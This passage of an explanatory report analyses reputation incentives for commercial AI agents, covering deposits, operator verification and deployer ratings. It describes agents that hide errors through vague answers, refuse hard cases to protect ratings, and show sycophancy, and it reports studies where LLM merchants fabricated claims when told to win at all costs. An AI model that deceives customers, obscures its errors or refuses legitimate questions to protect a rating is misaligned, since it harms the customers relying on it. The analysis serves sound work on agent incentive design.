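In the model, an agent that cheats also does not always benefit from taking a new name. In most of Gatta and colleagues' simulations, cheating was profitable in fewer situations when the agent had to start from nothing than when it kept its name with a lower score, because a long track record continues to attract business. New names that are easy to get are therefore most dangerous where customers quickly trust a newcomer.

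### Deposits, verified operators and deployers' ratings

A deposit gives an agent's operator something to lose besides its reputation. In the 90-cent example, suppose the operator must lock up a share of the money it handles and loses that share if it cheats, and that each dollar locked up costs it 3 cents per period. By Gatta and colleagues' formula, with a deposit of more than about 14 cents per dollar handled, a better reputation again strengthens the incentive to be honest. In one of their numerical examples, a large enough deposit removed every situation in which cheating was profitable.

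Deposits can weaken agents' incentive to do good work even when nobody cheats. The deposit grows with the amount of business, so each extra customer brings in less profit and agents gain less from a better rating. Gatta and colleagues prove that honest agents put no more effort into quality as the deposit rises, and may put in less. They recommend a deposit just large enough to prevent cheating.

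Their model covers deliberate cheating, but a deposit can also punish honest errors. In the earlier example, the company doesn't check because customers notice only half its errors. If it also forfeits S dollars for every error a customer notices, checking pays when q × d × (δV + S) ≥ k. With the earlier figures, a forfeit of 6 dollars is enough, but if customers notice only one error in ten, it has to be 106 dollars. A deposit can therefore make up for unnoticed errors, but only if someone knows roughly how many there are. Someone also has to rule on disputes, which is easy when the question is whether a refund reached the right account but much harder when it is whether advice was wrong.

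Hu and colleagues accept that large deposits could make throwaway identities too expensive. They object that this is economic regulation rather than reputation, and that it leaves an agent's parts as easy to swap as before. The first objection matters little to a customer, who only needs the incentive to be effective.

Another reply is to verify who operates the agent, so that the record follows the company even if it renames its software. Hu and colleagues concede that today's commercial services have identifiable operators who can bear the consequences. They expect this to become less common as agents hire other agents and some run without an owner. If the shop's agent hires a translation agent that hires a third, the shop may take the blame for an error it couldn't see or prevent. For a shop that runs its own support agent, the concern is still mostly hypothetical.

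The simplest arrangement is for customers to rate the deployer, such as an online shop. The shop keeps its rating when it changes models, so it has a reason to test a new model before installing it. But the rating also reflects the shop's prices and deliveries. If wrong refund decisions affect 1 customer in 200, they will hardly change the average, and the reviews don't name the model's developer. Separate ratings for the support agent would show its errors more clearly.

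Hu and colleagues would prefer to tie an agent's identity cryptographically to its exact configuration, so that any change triggers a new evaluation and resets the rating. They admit it is unclear how small a change should count. If every reworded instruction did, no agent would build up a record. For the shop, a reasonable compromise is to keep the rating with the company, publish the date of the last model change, and show ratings from before and after that date separately.

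### Where reputation and harm part

The reputation condition contains the company's future profit but not the error cost C. With the earlier figures, a 50-cent check prevents 2 dollars of expected harm if an error costs the customer 50 dollars, and 80 dollars if it costs 2,000 dollars. The company gains at most 76 cents from checking in either case. Reputation can therefore justify cheap checks on every answer, but not the far more expensive checks warranted before a deletion.

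A company can also protect its reputation by making errors harder to notice. Suppose it can word its answers so vaguely that customers notice only half the errors, at no cost to itself. The table applies the same figures to the company's four options.

| Option | Wrong answers per 100 | Lost business per answer (dollars) | Checking per answer (dollars) | Total (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear answers, no checks | 6 | 1.14 | 0 | 1.14 |
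| Clear answers, checks | 2 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Vague answers, no checks | 6 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Vague answers, checks | 2 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The company does best with vague answers and no checks, which leaves customers with three times as many errors as checking would. The wrong return period on the shop's help page unintentionally favored the shop in a similar way, since customers lost 40,000 dollars while the shop lost little goodwill. A wrongly refused refund does far less damage but leads to an angry review.

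Refusing hard cases can protect a rating too. Suppose an agent has a 30 percent chance of answering a question wrongly, and the customer would notice the error. Answering puts 5.70 dollars of future profit at risk, so a company that earns 1 dollar per answer is better off refusing, provided customers don't leave over refusals. But if a correct answer is worth 30 dollars to the customer and a wrong one costs her 20, answering would gain her 15 dollars on average.

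There is little direct evidence that models hide errors, become vague or refuse hard cases to protect a rating. Yang and colleagues' merchants stayed close to the complaint limit only when told to, and they did it badly. Hu and colleagues point to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which can arise when developers train models on people's preferences. Sycophancy shows that rewarding approval can produce errors that please users, but the reward came from training, not a public rating.

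Erlei and Meub's results contain slight evidence of excessive caution. Sellers instructed to be fair gave the expensive treatment for small problems about 22 percentage points more often when buyers could identify the sellers. The expensive treatment always works, so the buyer never sees a failure and can't judge whether the cost was justified. However, the pattern seems to have reversed in markets where sellers had to charge for the treatment they gave.

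None of these studies directly compares telling a model to protect its reputation with telling it to prevent harm, and the nearest evidence is mixed. In Erlei and Meub's markets, instructing sellers to consider the buyer nearly eliminated the cheap treatment of serious problems. Sellers that maximised their own profit cheated every time, even when they had a lasting reputation to protect. However, sellers that considered the buyer by maximising joint profit charged so little that they lost money.

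Yang and colleagues found that an ethical appeal did little to stop merchants fabricating when their instructions also told them to win at all costs. Only a warning about the reputation penalty helped much. It reduced fabrication to 48 percent for GPT-4.1-mini and 43 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but left the two open models at 72 and 81 percent. These results are compatible with Erlei and Meub's if the main goal matters most, because Erlei and Meub replaced the seller's goal, while Yang and colleagues added an appeal to honesty to a goal that rewarded lying.

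The shop should therefore make preventing losses its agent's main goal, including losses the customer would never notice, and be wary of also telling it to keep ratings high. It can use old cases to test how a ratings instruction changes the agent's behavior. If the agent, when told to protect the rating, escalates doubtful refusals but not equally doubtful statements about return periods, it is responding to the risk of complaints instead of the harm.
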